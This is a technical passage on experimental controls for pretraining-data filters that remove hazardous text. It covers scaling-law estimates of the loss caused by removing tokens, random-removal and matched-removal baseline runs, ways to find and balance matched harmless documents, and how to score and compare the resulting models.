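Hoffmann and colleagues' constants are B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The body of their paper rounds β to 0.28, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found the more exact figure in comments in the paper's source file (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists the same constants. For a run of 550 billion tokens, the length O'Brien and colleagues used, the third term is 0.1857. Removing 8.42% of the tokens leaves about 504 billion and raises the term to 0.1904, so the predicted loss rises by about 0.005 nats.

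Besiroglu and colleagues have since refitted these constants to 240 of the original data points, which they reconstructed from a published chart. They got quite different values, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a separate fit for C4, a large collection of web pages.

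Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta published a newer fit in *Skaling* (2026). They found that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors when a model is very big or very small for its amount of data. The law treats the effects of model size and data as independent, so they raised the sum of those two terms to a power k, which lets the effect of one depend on the other. They fitted both forms to their grid of 134 training runs. The table shows what each set of constants predicts for the same removal. Where the formula needs a model size, we use 6.9 billion parameters, the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

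| Constants | Predicted rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.0047 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected fit | 0.0035 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 | 0.0034 |
| Videau and colleagues, Chinchilla form | about 0.0045 |
| Videau and colleagues, form with power k | about 0.007 |

All five predictions are small and within about a factor of two of each other. A rise of 0.005 nats means the model gives the correct next token about half a percent less probability on average. Videau and colleagues publish rounded constants, so the figures from their fits could be off in the last digit.

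A scaling law's error on a single run is often as large as the volume loss. The formula that Videau and colleagues fitted was off by 0.33% on average within the range of their runs, or about 0.007 nats for a model with a loss of 2. But two predictions for nearly identical runs are probably off in the same direction, so most of the error should cancel when the developer subtracts one from the other.

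Extrapolation is a bigger worry. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit did. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs went up to 500 billion tokens, so 550 billion is only slightly outside their range. A developer training on 10 trillion tokens would do better to fit a scaling law to their own smaller runs than to rely on any single published fit.

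These estimates apply to shorter training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that standard scaling laws count repeated tokens the same as fresh ones, so the developer has to correct for repetition separately. In the 550-billion-token run, the model would see about 46 billion tokens twice. If each repeated token is worth 0.87 of a fresh one, the lowest value that Chai and Xiong found for a second pass, the run is equivalent to 544 billion fresh tokens. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the loss then rises by only 0.0006 nats.

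Other experiments suggest that repeating data recovers most of the performance lost by training on fewer unique tokens. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of web text, and another on a random 20 billion of those tokens twice, running each setup three times. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, rose from 16.27 to 16.39 on non-web text, a rise in loss of about 0.007 nats. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues predict a rise of about 0.08 nats, roughly ten times as large, for a model trained on the 20 billion tokens only once. The comparison is rough because the test text is of a different kind from the text used to fit those constants.

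### When the volume loss stops being small

The volume loss grows quickly as the corpus shrinks or the removed share rises. This table uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and assumes that training is shortened to one pass through the remaining text.

| Corpus | 0.5% removed | 8.42% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
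| 10 billion tokens | 0.0008 | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 550 billion tokens | 0.0002 | 0.0035 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Academic experiments tend to fall in the top half of the table. A filter that removes 20% of a 10-billion-token corpus is predicted to cause a volume loss of 0.04 nats, more than ten times the figure for the *Deep Ignorance* example. A small experiment can therefore have a large volume loss even if the same filter would cause almost none in a commercial training run.

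Repetition helps less when the model is already repeating its text. Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition depends on

z = (R − 1)N/U

where, in this formula only, R is the number of passes through the text and U is the number of different tokens in it. The loss rises by about 0.02z^1.07 bits per byte compared with the same amount of fresh text. Suppose a model has 20 training tokens per parameter and makes four passes through its corpus. Then z is 0.6 and repetition costs about 0.012 bits per byte. If a filter removes half of the corpus, the model needs eight passes to keep its token budget, z rises to 2.8, and the cost is about 0.061. The difference is about 0.14 nats per token, far more than anything in the examples above with hundreds of billions of tokens.

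The same formula shows when repetition is harmless. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, trained a model of 124 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. Limiting the data to 10 billion different tokens, each seen 3.36 times on average, made no difference to the model's performance. Here z is only 0.03, so the formula predicts that repetition raises the loss by well under 0.001 bits per byte.

A small corpus hurts larger models more. With 1 billion different tokens, Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and their 2-billion-parameter model after about four. Lovelace and colleagues also found that repetition does more damage as models grow or text gets scarcer, and that each extra pass does more damage than the one before. Strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small, cut this penalty by about 70%. A volume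 loss that is tiny in a small model may be larger in a much larger model trained on the same text.

Rare subjects are the hardest case, because a scaling law predicts the average loss over all text, while a target test may depend on a few documents. If a fact appears in k unrelated documents, randomly removing a share s of the documents removes all k with probability s^k. When 8.42% is removed, the probability is about 8% for a fact in one document and 0.7% for a fact in two. When 20% is removed, the probabilities are 20% and 4%. Repeating other text doesn't bring the fact back. A target test of facts that each appear in one document could therefore fall noticeably even though the average loss hardly changes. Models probably learn few facts from a single mention, which limits this effect, but the effect is still the main reason not to convert a predicted loss in nats directly into a predicted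 test score.

Having too little text on the target subject can also spoil the experiment, even before any is removed. Rathi and Radford first trained on a general web corpus and found that even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on biomedical tests. They switched to FineWeb-Edu, which had enough biomedical text for the models to do reasonably well. On the first corpus, a control run's score on the target test could hardly have dropped, so U − R would have been close to zero whatever the true volume loss.

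### Random baselines in data-pruning research

For years, researchers have compared data pruning methods, which select part of a corpus to train a better model, with random selection to test whether the selected text is better than average. Nearly the same control can test whether the text a filter removes mattered more than average, and researchers can make nearly the same mistakes with it.

A common mistake is to match the number of documents instead of the number of tokens. Feng, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Document Selection for Efficient Encoder Pretraining*, selected documents similar to a target collection and compared them with an equal number chosen at random. Their method tended to pick short documents, so at the smallest sizes, 0.5% and 1% of the corpus, it selected less text than the random baseline. The selected text still did better, so their result was stronger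 than it looked. A filter that tends to remove long documents would create the opposite bias. A control that removed the same number of random documents would lose fewer tokens than the filtered run, and the developer would mistake some of the volume loss for topic-wide or targeted loss.

Feng and colleagues also didn't repeat their random selection with other seeds, because of the cost. They list this as a limitation and expect results from random sets of only 0.5% or 1% of the documents to vary a lot. In a filtering experiment, the random-removal run keeps most of the corpus, so two random draws share most of their text and should give more similar models. The variation is still worth measuring when a target test depends on rare documents.

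Tirumala and colleagues kept the token budget fixed by enlarging the pool. To select a quarter of the documents, they started with a pool four times as large, so every model trained on the same number of fresh tokens. Their random baseline is therefore ordinary training on a random sample, as in a filtering experiment that refills from the same pool. This is the right baseline for their question, since a developer with a huge pool would otherwise sample from it at random. It can't show the effect of having less text, which they measured separately with the two passes through 20 billion tokens.

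Fan and Jaggi's experiments, published in November 2026, also test the selection procedure itself. Their method scores documents during training by how much they should improve the model on a chosen set of target texts, and the main baseline is uniform random sampling. As a negative control, they ran the method with target texts spread evenly over 16 topics, which resembles what random sampling already provides. The selected documents had nearly the same mix of topics as a random sample, and benchmark scores were similar, but the loss on general web text was 0.013 to 0.033 nats higher than with random sampling.

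That difference is several times the volume loss that the scaling laws predict for the 550-billion-token example, and it came from a selection procedure that kept the overall mix of topics almost unchanged. The closest equivalent for a hazard filter would be to run the whole pipeline with a classifier trained to recognise something harmless that is spread evenly through the corpus. If the resulting model does worse than the random-removal run, part of the filter's effect comes from the kind of documents any classifier tends to pick, such as long or unusually uniform ones.

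The same study compares methods at equal computation as well as equal tokens. One earlier method beat random sampling at equal tokens but did worse when the computation used to score the documents was counted. Filtering studies should match tokens because they measure what a model learned from its text. The computation needed to run the classifier matters when a developer is deciding whether to use the filter at all.

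### Whether a small removal needs a random-removal run

Developers have good reason to skip the run when the removed share is small. Every estimate above puts the volume loss from removing 8.42% of 550 billion tokens at 0.007 nats or less, and repetition cuts this to well under 0.001. Chai and Xiong treat differences below 0.002 bits per byte (about 0.006 nats per token) as too small to measure reliably in their own experiments, so a single random-removal run would be unlikely to detect the volume loss. The run costs as much as the filtered run, and a developer could instead spend that money on a matched-removal run, which tests a much more likely explanation for the drop in the hazard score.

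The random-removal run is worth including because the scaling law predicts average loss, while the developer cares about a hazard score. No published scaling law predicts how many questions on a biosecurity test a model will get wrong, and the connection between loss and score is weaker for rare facts. The run also catches practical errors. If the code that removes documents also disturbs the order of training, drops part of the corpus or shortens the learning-rate schedule, U − R will be larger than the law predicts, and the developer will know that the hazardous text isn't the problem. The negative control in *DAiSy* illustrates that a step that should be neutral may not be.

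A random-removal run is useful even if it matches the unfiltered run as expected, because the small differences between them on each test give an early estimate of the noise. The developer needs that estimate to judge every other comparison. A second unfiltered run with a different seed and a different data sample would give a similar estimate, but it wouldn't test the removal code.

If the filter removes around 1% or less of a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, the calculation is probably enough, and the money for a random-removal run is better spent elsewhere. The developer should then report the predicted volume loss and the constants behind it, so that readers know U − R is an estimate. Skipping the run is hard to justify when the filter removes a tenth or more of a corpus of around 10 billion tokens, or when training already repeats the text several times. In between, a cheaper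 option is to train small unfiltered and random-removal models, with several random draws, and check whether the measured loss is close to the prediction. The small models should have about as many training tokens per parameter as the full-size one, because the harm from repetition depends on the amount of text relative to the size of the model.

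## Building the matched-removal run from harmless text on the same subject

The matched-removal run is harder to build than the random-removal run, which needs only a random draw and a token count. The developer has to decide which documents are on the hazard's subject, which of those are harmless, and which harmless ones are similar enough to the filtered text. A bad choice changes M, and therefore both the topic-wide loss (R − M) and the targeted loss (M − F). If the matched text is too different from the text the filter removed, the targeted loss will probably be too large. If it is too similar, removing it may also remove some of the hazardous knowledge, which would make the targeted loss too small.

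### Defining the subject and leaving out hazardous text

The developer should write down the subject's boundaries before training any model, so that the results can't influence them. For a filter aimed at biological weapons, the subject might include virology, bacteriology, immunology and molecular biology lab methods, but exclude ecology and botany.

Existing collections can supply some of the text. For *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) collected narrow sets of text on dual-use subjects, which have both helpful and harmful uses. They took virology from Europe PMC, a repository of life-science papers, and nuclear physics partly from the US Department of Energy's research archive. They also kept general scientific papers in the rest of the corpus and processed them in the same way, so that a difference between models would reflect knowledge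 of the subject and not familiarity with the format of a paper. Defining a subject by its sources is easy, but it misses text on the subject in ordinary web pages.

The developer must then remove the hazardous documents from the list of candidates. Most candidates have already passed the filter, so running it again adds little. A more accurate check, such as a large model working from a written description of the hazard, is practical because the candidates are a small part of the corpus. In the invented corpus, all the biology text makes up 5% of the tokens.

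A biologist should then read a random sample of what remains. If a sample of 300 documents contains nothing hazardous, the true share of hazardous documents is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the sample size.

The matched set can include the filter's false positives, which are harmless biology documents that closely resemble the target. Suppose the developer puts all 1.4 billion tokens of them into the matched set and adds 1.1 billion tokens of other harmless biology. Both runs then omit the same 1.4 billion tokens and differ only in the other 1.1 billion removed, which are hazardous in the filtered run and harmless in the matched-removal run. This isolates the effect of the hazardous text well. But the matched-removal run now depends on the classifier's choices, so it no longer shows whether the classifier did better than a cruder cut to the subject. A developer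 who wants to test this should leave the false positives out of the matched set.

### Ways to find candidates

| Method | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword hits that a classifier clears | Harmless documents that use the hazard's vocabulary | Plain-language text, and text that uses other terms |
| Documents just below the filter's threshold | The documents most like the target by the filter's own score | Documents that the classifier never scored |
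| Lexical search (BM25) | Documents that share rare words with a set of subject texts | Paraphrases and other languages |
| Embedding distance | Documents with a similar meaning | Differences in genre and technical level |
| Influence scores | Documents that most affect a model's answers | Documents whose content many others repeat |

A developer with a two-stage filter can build the matched-removal run from documents it already has, those that the blocklist flags and the classifier clears. These documents share the hazard's vocabulary but, if the classifier is right, not its content. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist by having a language model list the key terms in 24,453 hazard-related documents from the makers of WMDP, so a search with those terms probably favours research writing and misses text such as a nurse's plain account of an infection. There may also be too few cleared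 documents to match the number removed. In the last stage of their training data, the classifier cleared slightly fewer documents than it left for removal.

Documents that score just below the filter's cut-off are easy to find and very similar to the ones removed, but the hazardous documents the filter missed are also likely to be among them. In the invented corpus, the filter leaves 0.1 billion hazardous tokens behind. If most of these score just below the cut-off, a matched set from that band could remove almost all of them, while the filtered run keeps them. The band may also contain few documents, because many classifiers give most documents a score close to 0 or 1.

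**Lexical search.** BM25, a standard ranking formula for search engines, scores a document d against a set of query words:

score(d) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, d)(k₁ + 1) / [f(w, d) + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/L)]

The sum is over the query words w. IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, f(w, d) is the number of times w appears in document d, |d| is the document's length and L is the average length. The constants k₁ and b limit the effect of repetition and of long documents.

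Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25 to find the pretraining documents that help a model answer exam questions. For each question that the model had just learned to answer, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring documents, replaced them with low-scoring text of the same length, and repeated that stretch of training. In a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. When they chose the documents with embeddings instead, accuracy fell to 59.4%.

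They also asked GPT-5 to judge samples of the documents their search methods returned. Depending on the method and the question set, 40% to 92% were on the question's topic, but only 10% to 61% contained enough to answer it. That was a weakness for their purpose, but a developer looking for text on the subject without the hazardous facts wants the on-topic documents that don't contain enough to answer the question.

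**Embedding distance.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing billions of documents this way takes too much computation, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a shortcut. The researchers embedded a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of their corpus, and ranked them by similarity to benchmark questions. They then trained a much faster classifier to recognise the top tenth and ran it over the whole corpus. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. A developer should therefore choose candidates by rank, since a fixed cutoff such as 0.8 might select nothing.

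Embeddings are much better at recognising what a document is about than how it is written. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested embedding models and simpler word-counting methods on 62,899 documents with library-style labels. The best F1 score, averaged over the labels, was 0.89 for subject and 0.26 for genre. The gap is partly because there were 133 genres and only 21 subjects. Performance was close to chance at telling whether two documents had the same register (how formal or technical the writing is). Matching on embedding distance alone could therefore pair a virology paper with a children's page about viruses.

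**Influence scores.** These estimate how much a training document d changed a model's loss on a question q:

τ(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The gradients ∇L(q) and ∇L(d) describe how small changes to the model's parameters would change its loss on the question and on the document. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the training loss. Researchers approximate H⁻¹ because computing it exactly is impractical for a large model.

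Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because the invented facts used distinctive names. The researchers traced much of the problem to averaging over whole documents, which obscures the effect of the few words that matter. Changing the loss function and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

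Choosing the matched set by influence score would be risky even if the scores were better, because the highest-scoring documents teach the most target knowledge. BM25 and embeddings are safer for finding candidates, and using both should find more than either alone. Influence scores are more useful for checking the finished set. If the matched documents influence the model's answers to the target questions about as much as the hazardous ones do, the match is too close.

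### Matching the documents

The developer matches the candidates to everything the filter removed, including text it removed by mistake. Bommarito points out that subject, genre and writing level tend to be correlated in real collections. A set chosen only by subject will therefore usually differ from the removed text in other ways, and M − F will include the effect of those differences.

Five features matter most: length, source, quality score, technical level and closeness to the target. Quality scores usually come from the classifier that selected the corpus in the first place. Technical level needs its own measure because embeddings are poor at it. One simple measure is how common a document's words are. Dai and colleagues averaged this quantity over the words of each sentence:

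log[(c(w) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here c(w) is the number of times the word w appears in the corpus, N is the total number of words and V is the number of different words. Technical writing uses rarer words, so it gets a lower average.

The developer can measure closeness to the target as a document's average similarity to a set of hazard-related documents. The filter's own score won't work, because every document the filter removed scored above the cut-off and almost every candidate scored below it.

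A practical method is to require an exact match on source and training stage, sort documents into length bands, and then look for the nearest candidates on the other three features. The developer picks one of the ten nearest at random and uses each candidate only once. Picking at random, rather than always taking the nearest, gives a different set each time, so the developer can repeat the run and see how much the result depends on which documents were picked.

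Matching by length brings the two token totals close together. The developer then adds or drops a few documents until the totals agree, counting tokens the same way as for the random-removal run.

### Checking the balance

The usual way to check a match is the standardised mean difference, which medical researchers use to compare patients who got a treatment with patients who didn't:

SMD = (x̄_F − x̄_M) / √[(s_F² + s_M²)/2]

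x̄_F is the average of a feature over the documents the filter removed, x̄_M is the average over the matched documents, and s_F and s_M are the standard deviations. For a yes-or-no feature with proportion p, s² is p(1 − p). A common rule of thumb is that a difference below 0.1 in either direction is small enough. A significance test would be less useful here, because with millions of documents even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

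In this invented example, the developer compares the filter's documents with a random draw of harmless biology, then with a matched set. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Feature | Filter's documents | Random harmless biology | SMD | Matched set | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 1,800 (1,500) | 1,200 (1,100) | 0.46 | 1,760 (1,450) | 0.03 |
| Share from journals | 40% | 15% | 0.58 | 38% | 0.04 |
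| Quality score, 0 to 5 | 3.1 (0.8) | 2.7 (0.9) | 0.47 | 3.05 (0.8) | 0.06 |
| School grade needed to read it | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.5 (3.5) | 0.77 | 13.6 (3.0) | 0.13 |
| Similarity to hazard documents | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.25 (0.10) | 2.30 | 0.38 (0.08) | 1.10 |

In the random draw, the difference in length is 600 tokens. The average of 1,500² and 1,100² is 1,730,000, its square root is about 1,315, and 600 divided by 1,315 is 0.46.

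Matching balances the first three features. Reading grade is just over the limit, so the developer should match on it more tightly and check again. Similarity to hazard documents is still far out of balance, and matching can't fully correct this because the filter chose its documents partly for this feature. The developer should report the remaining gap, since it shows how far the matched text is from the target.

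The filtered documents and the matched set can have the same mean length but different distributions of length. For example, the filter might remove many short abstracts and a few whole books, while the matched set contains only medium-length articles. Comparing the standard deviations or plotting both distributions would show the difference.

A developer can also compare the mix of tokens in the filtered and matched-removal corpora by computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Nadkarni and colleagues used it to measure how far each of their edits shifted the overall mix of tokens. In one case, replacing 2.2% of the documents gave 0.010 and replacing 43.7% gave 0.096. If the matched-removal corpus is not closer to the filtered corpus than the random-removal corpus is, the matching has achieved little.

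### A worked case from grammar

The grammar study by Dai and colleagues is the clearest example of this design. It isn't about hazards, but the researchers matched their control groups and checked the balance much as a developer would for a filter.

Their corpus was 2,442,181 sentences from English Wikipedia, and their models had 67 million parameters. To test a grammatical pattern, they gave a model pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. One pair was "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain".

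They trained five reference models on the full corpus, which differed only in their initial parameters. For each model and pattern, they used influence scores to pick 60,000 sentences to remove from those that did not contain the pattern. They calculated the scores from one set of sentence pairs and measured accuracy on another, so the selection couldn't simply fit the test.

The main control was a set of random sentences. For each influential sentence, they picked one at random from the 10 unused sentences of the same length with the closest average word frequency. The lengths matched almost exactly, and the standardised mean difference in word frequency was about 0.02. They picked the shared-vocabulary control by BM25 score. They also removed direct evidence, meaning sentences that contained the pattern, for the five patterns with enough of it.

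Each retrained model started from the same initial parameters as its reference model and saw the remaining sentences in the same order. The researchers tested both after the same number of passes through the data. Training 270 models this way took most of the study's 5,700 GPU-hours.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for five of the patterns.

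| Pattern | Full corpus | Random removed | BM25 picks removed | Influential removed | Direct evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Those horses", not "that horses" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 | Not run |
| Singular or plural verb | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 92.3 |
| Verb after a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| "Only" before "ever" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 | Not run |
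| "More than" or "at least" after "no" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 | 71.3 |

Removing the random sentences changed accuracy by less than 5 points for every pattern. The BM25 group is the closest to a matched-removal run for a hazard filter, because its sentences look like the target but lack the pattern. Removing it also had little effect in most cases. The median gap between the BM25 and influential groups across the 15 patterns was 14 points, so the choice of control hardly changed the conclusion.

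They also tested each retrained model on the patterns whose evidence they hadn't removed. Removing the influential sentences for a pattern lowered accuracy relative to the reference model by a median of 11.4 points on that pattern and 0.3 points on the others. The average drop was 2.2 points on other patterns in the same grammatical category and 0.4 points on patterns in different categories.

Dai and colleagues saw the largest drops on patterns that the reference models had barely learned, and they warn that removal may only have shifted the models' preferences about the wording of the test sentences. They also didn't check by hand how many sentences containing the pattern had ended up in the influential group.

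Tests of hazard filters can follow the procedure Dai and colleagues used, with matched sets of equal size, the same initial parameters and data order, several repeats, and separate questions for selecting and testing. Their effect sizes don't carry over, because sentences all over the corpus support a grammatical pattern, while a hazardous fact may appear in only a few documents. They also picked the text whose removal would do the most damage, whereas a hazard filter picks text by its content. Their matched random sentences weren't on any particular subject, so that comparison alone couldn't show a topic-wide loss.

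Experiments with facts are somewhat closer to the hazard case. Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before a model would have learned it. Accuracy fell but was still 31 to 67 points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. When they removed every document that mentioned either part, 17% to 44% of the batch, the models didn't learn the facts at all. Scores on other facts barely changed, so the smaller amount of text wasn't the cause. Text on the same subject can evidently help a model learn a fact even when the text doesn't state that fact, and a matched-removal run is meant to measure this kind of help.

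### Where matching fails

A narrow subject may not have enough harmless text to match what the filter removes. Suppose a field has 2 billion tokens, 1.2 billion of them hazardous, and the filter removes all the hazardous ones. Only 0.8 billion harmless tokens are left to match them. The developer can widen the subject, which makes the match looser, or compare smaller removals by taking out a random 0.8 billion of the hazardous tokens in one run and the 0.8 billion harmless tokens in the other. But removing only some of the hazardous text probably understates the filter's effect, as seems to have happened with direct evidence in the grammar study. Widening the subject is better when neighbouring fields have similar kinds of documents, and the developer should report how much of the matched set came from outside the original subject.

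**Hazardous facts in harmless documents.** A review of vaccine research may include a paragraph on how a virus became more infectious. If the matched set contains many such documents, M will fall because the model has lost some of the target knowledge, and the developer will mistake this for topic-wide loss. If 2% of the 2.5 billion matched tokens in the invented corpus were hazardous, the control would lose 50 million tokens of hazardous text, about 4% of the amount in the filter's target. That would matter mainly for facts that appear in few places. Instead of removing whole documents, the developer can remove only the passages around the hazardous ones, but the filtered run would then need the same treatment for a fair comparison.

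Even professional cataloguers disagree about what a document's subject is. Bommarito cites a comparison of library records for 465,187 works, in which different cataloguers assigned at least one broad subject heading in common for 93.3% of the works but identical sets of headings for only 39.4%. Specialists will probably also disagree about whether a paper on bat immunology belongs with virology. To test how much the exact boundary matters, the developer can build one matched set from a narrow definition of the subject and another from a broad one. If both give similar values of M − F, the boundary isn't important. Otherwise, the developer should report both values, since neither definition is clearly right.

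The more closely the matched documents resemble the hazardous ones, the more of the same knowledge they teach. In the extreme case, the control removes the target knowledge too, M falls as far as F, and a filter that works well appears to cause no targeted loss. Epidemiologists call a similar mistake overmatching. In the grammar study, removing influential sentences that didn't contain a pattern hurt more than removing the same number that did. Likewise, if a hazard experiment chose its harmless text by influence on the target questions, removing that text could lower the score more than the filter did, making the targeted loss negative.

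No balance check can detect overlap between the matched set and the target, because an overlapping set will look very well balanced. The best protection is to define closeness by subject matter and never use the target test's questions to search for candidates. A developer with the resources for two matched-removal runs should remove text closer to the target in one than in the other. A large difference between their target scores would show that closeness is affecting the result.

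### Removing an unrelated subject instead

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by removing text on an equally narrow subject unrelated to the hazard. If the filter removes 2.5 billion tokens of mostly advanced biology, the control might remove as many tokens of geology from similar sources. Unlike a random draw from the whole corpus, this run shows whether removing any concentrated block of specialist text lowers the target score.

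Roland and colleagues trained similar models for comparison in a study of how to give different users models with different abilities. These models had 800 million parameters, and each was trained with different subjects filtered out. The corpus had 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four narrow subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. Each filtered model kept at most one of the four, so a model that kept virology had lost the other three, which makes it an unrelated-subject control for virology.

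They ran the same design on children's stories, with four story topics in place of the four subjects. They measured the fraction of the unfiltered model's training needed to reach the filtered model's loss. A model that kept stories about alien encounters and lost the other three topics scored 0.99 on alien encounters, so losing the other topics had almost no effect on its performance there. It scored 0.65 on stories about deadlines, one of the lost topics.

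A developer testing filters for several distant subjects can get this control without an extra training run. The model trained without hazardous biology text serves as the control for the cybersecurity filter, and vice versa, as long as the two filters remove similar amounts of text. The subjects need to be far apart because related subjects can depend on some of the same text. In the grammar study, two of the patterns, agreement with and without an adjective between the words, shared 38% of their influential sentences, and removing the evidence for either lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

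The control should also include a test on the subject it removes. If removing 2.5 billion tokens of geology doesn't lower a geology score, the tests may not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of that much text on a subject, and an unchanged hazard score would prove little.

A run that removes text on an unrelated subject, such as geology, can't replace the matched-removal run, because it leaves ordinary biology text in the training data. If the filtered model does worse on the hazard test than both the unfiltered model and the model trained without geology text, the developer knows that losing biology text caused the drop, but not whether the hazardous part of that text was responsible.

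### No hazard study appears to have run this control

No published experiment on filtering hazardous text appears to include a matched-removal run. O'Brien and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with models trained on two strengths of filter. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on unfiltered data and on data with progressively larger sets of viral proteins removed. They used matching only for the test items, comparing viral proteins with non-viral ones of similar length and structure to measure how well models predict which parts of a protein touch each other.

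Protein data would be a good place to try the control, because every sequence is already labeled with the organism it comes from. The narrowest filter that Maiwald and colleagues trained with removed the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries. A matched-removal run could keep those proteins and instead remove the same amount of sequence, in proteins of similar length, from viruses that infect only bacteria. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering some viral families had little effect on the others, so this run would probably score close to the unfiltered model on human viruses. The result is harder to predict for ordinary text, where subjects overlap much more.

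## Scoring the runs and testing the differences

After training, the developer has to put the four models' scores on scales that make different tests comparable, then check whether the runs differ by more than noise would produce.

### Accuracy above chance

A model that knows nothing about a subject still gets about 25% on a four-option test, so only the part of a score above 25% can reflect knowledge. Chen and colleagues divide the filtered model's accuracy above chance by the unfiltered model's:

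relative score = (F − c) / (U − c)

Here c is the accuracy of random guessing. A relative score of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. In the invented four-run example, the target scores were 44 for the unfiltered run, 43.5 for random removal, 41 for matched removal and 33 for the filtered run. The relative scores of the last three are 0.97, 0.84 and 0.42. Filtering therefore cut the unfiltered model's score above chance by 58%, and removing an equal amount of harmless biology text cut it by 16%.

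Relative scores exaggerate small changes when the unfiltered model scores only slightly above chance. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on the hazard test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That drop of 2.9 points is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin above chance. They give an error of ±0.4 points on each score. If that is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the true relative reduction could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. Developers should report the raw scores next to the relative ones so that readers can see how small the underlying differences are.

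*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how language models learn a grammatical construction, uses another scale. On its two-option test, where guessing scores 50%, it converts an accuracy of a percent into

L = [s((a − 50)/5) − s(−10)] / [s(10) − s(−10)], where s(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

Going from 45% to 50% adds 0.04 to L, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.10. This keeps random movement around chance from looking like learning, but it also shrinks real differences there. Hazard scores are often close to chance, so the simpler relative score is probably the better choice for a filtering experiment.

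### Gaps in loss

For text, the simplest measure is the loss gap, the filtered model's loss minus the unfiltered model's, in nats per token. If the unfiltered model has a loss of 2.50 on biology articles and the filtered model has a loss of 2.80, the gap is 0.30 nats. Since e^−0.30 is 0.74, the filtered model gives the correct next token about 26% less probability on average. Its perplexity is e^0.30, or 1.35, times the unfiltered model's. Chen and colleagues turn this ratio into a score for prose and code by subtracting it from 2, which would give 0.65 here.

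A gap in average loss might come from a few tokens to which the model now gives very low probability, while it predicts the rest as well as before. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss on individual tokens, and found that their alternative to filtering had raised it broadly across the biology test.

They also calibrated each model before measuring it, by training a bias that shifts the model's output scores for each token in the vocabulary. Without calibration, a model may give certain words far too little probability, which makes its loss very high even though a small correction would fix most of it. A developer who calibrates one run has to calibrate all four in the same way.

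Loss also makes some filtering methods look more effective than they are. Rathi and Radford point out that masking the loss on medical tokens directly affects what the test measures, so they also tested their largest models on questions.

### Converting a loss gap into training compute

Equal gaps in loss don't mean equal drops in ability. Shilov and colleagues note that lowering the loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and computation than lowering it from 3 to 2. They therefore ask how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had already used this kind of comparison to measure how much computation a better training recipe saves.

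The developer trains unfiltered models of several sizes, measures their loss on a test set and fits the curve

ℓ = αC^−β

where ℓ is the loss, C is the training computation, and α and β are constants. Shilov and colleagues used four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They estimated C as 6 × parameters × tokens, and fitted separate curves for biology, neighbouring subjects and general knowledge. If the full-size unfiltered model lies on the curve, the filtered model's equivalent share of its computation is

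C_eq / C = (ℓ_U / ℓ_F)^(1/β)

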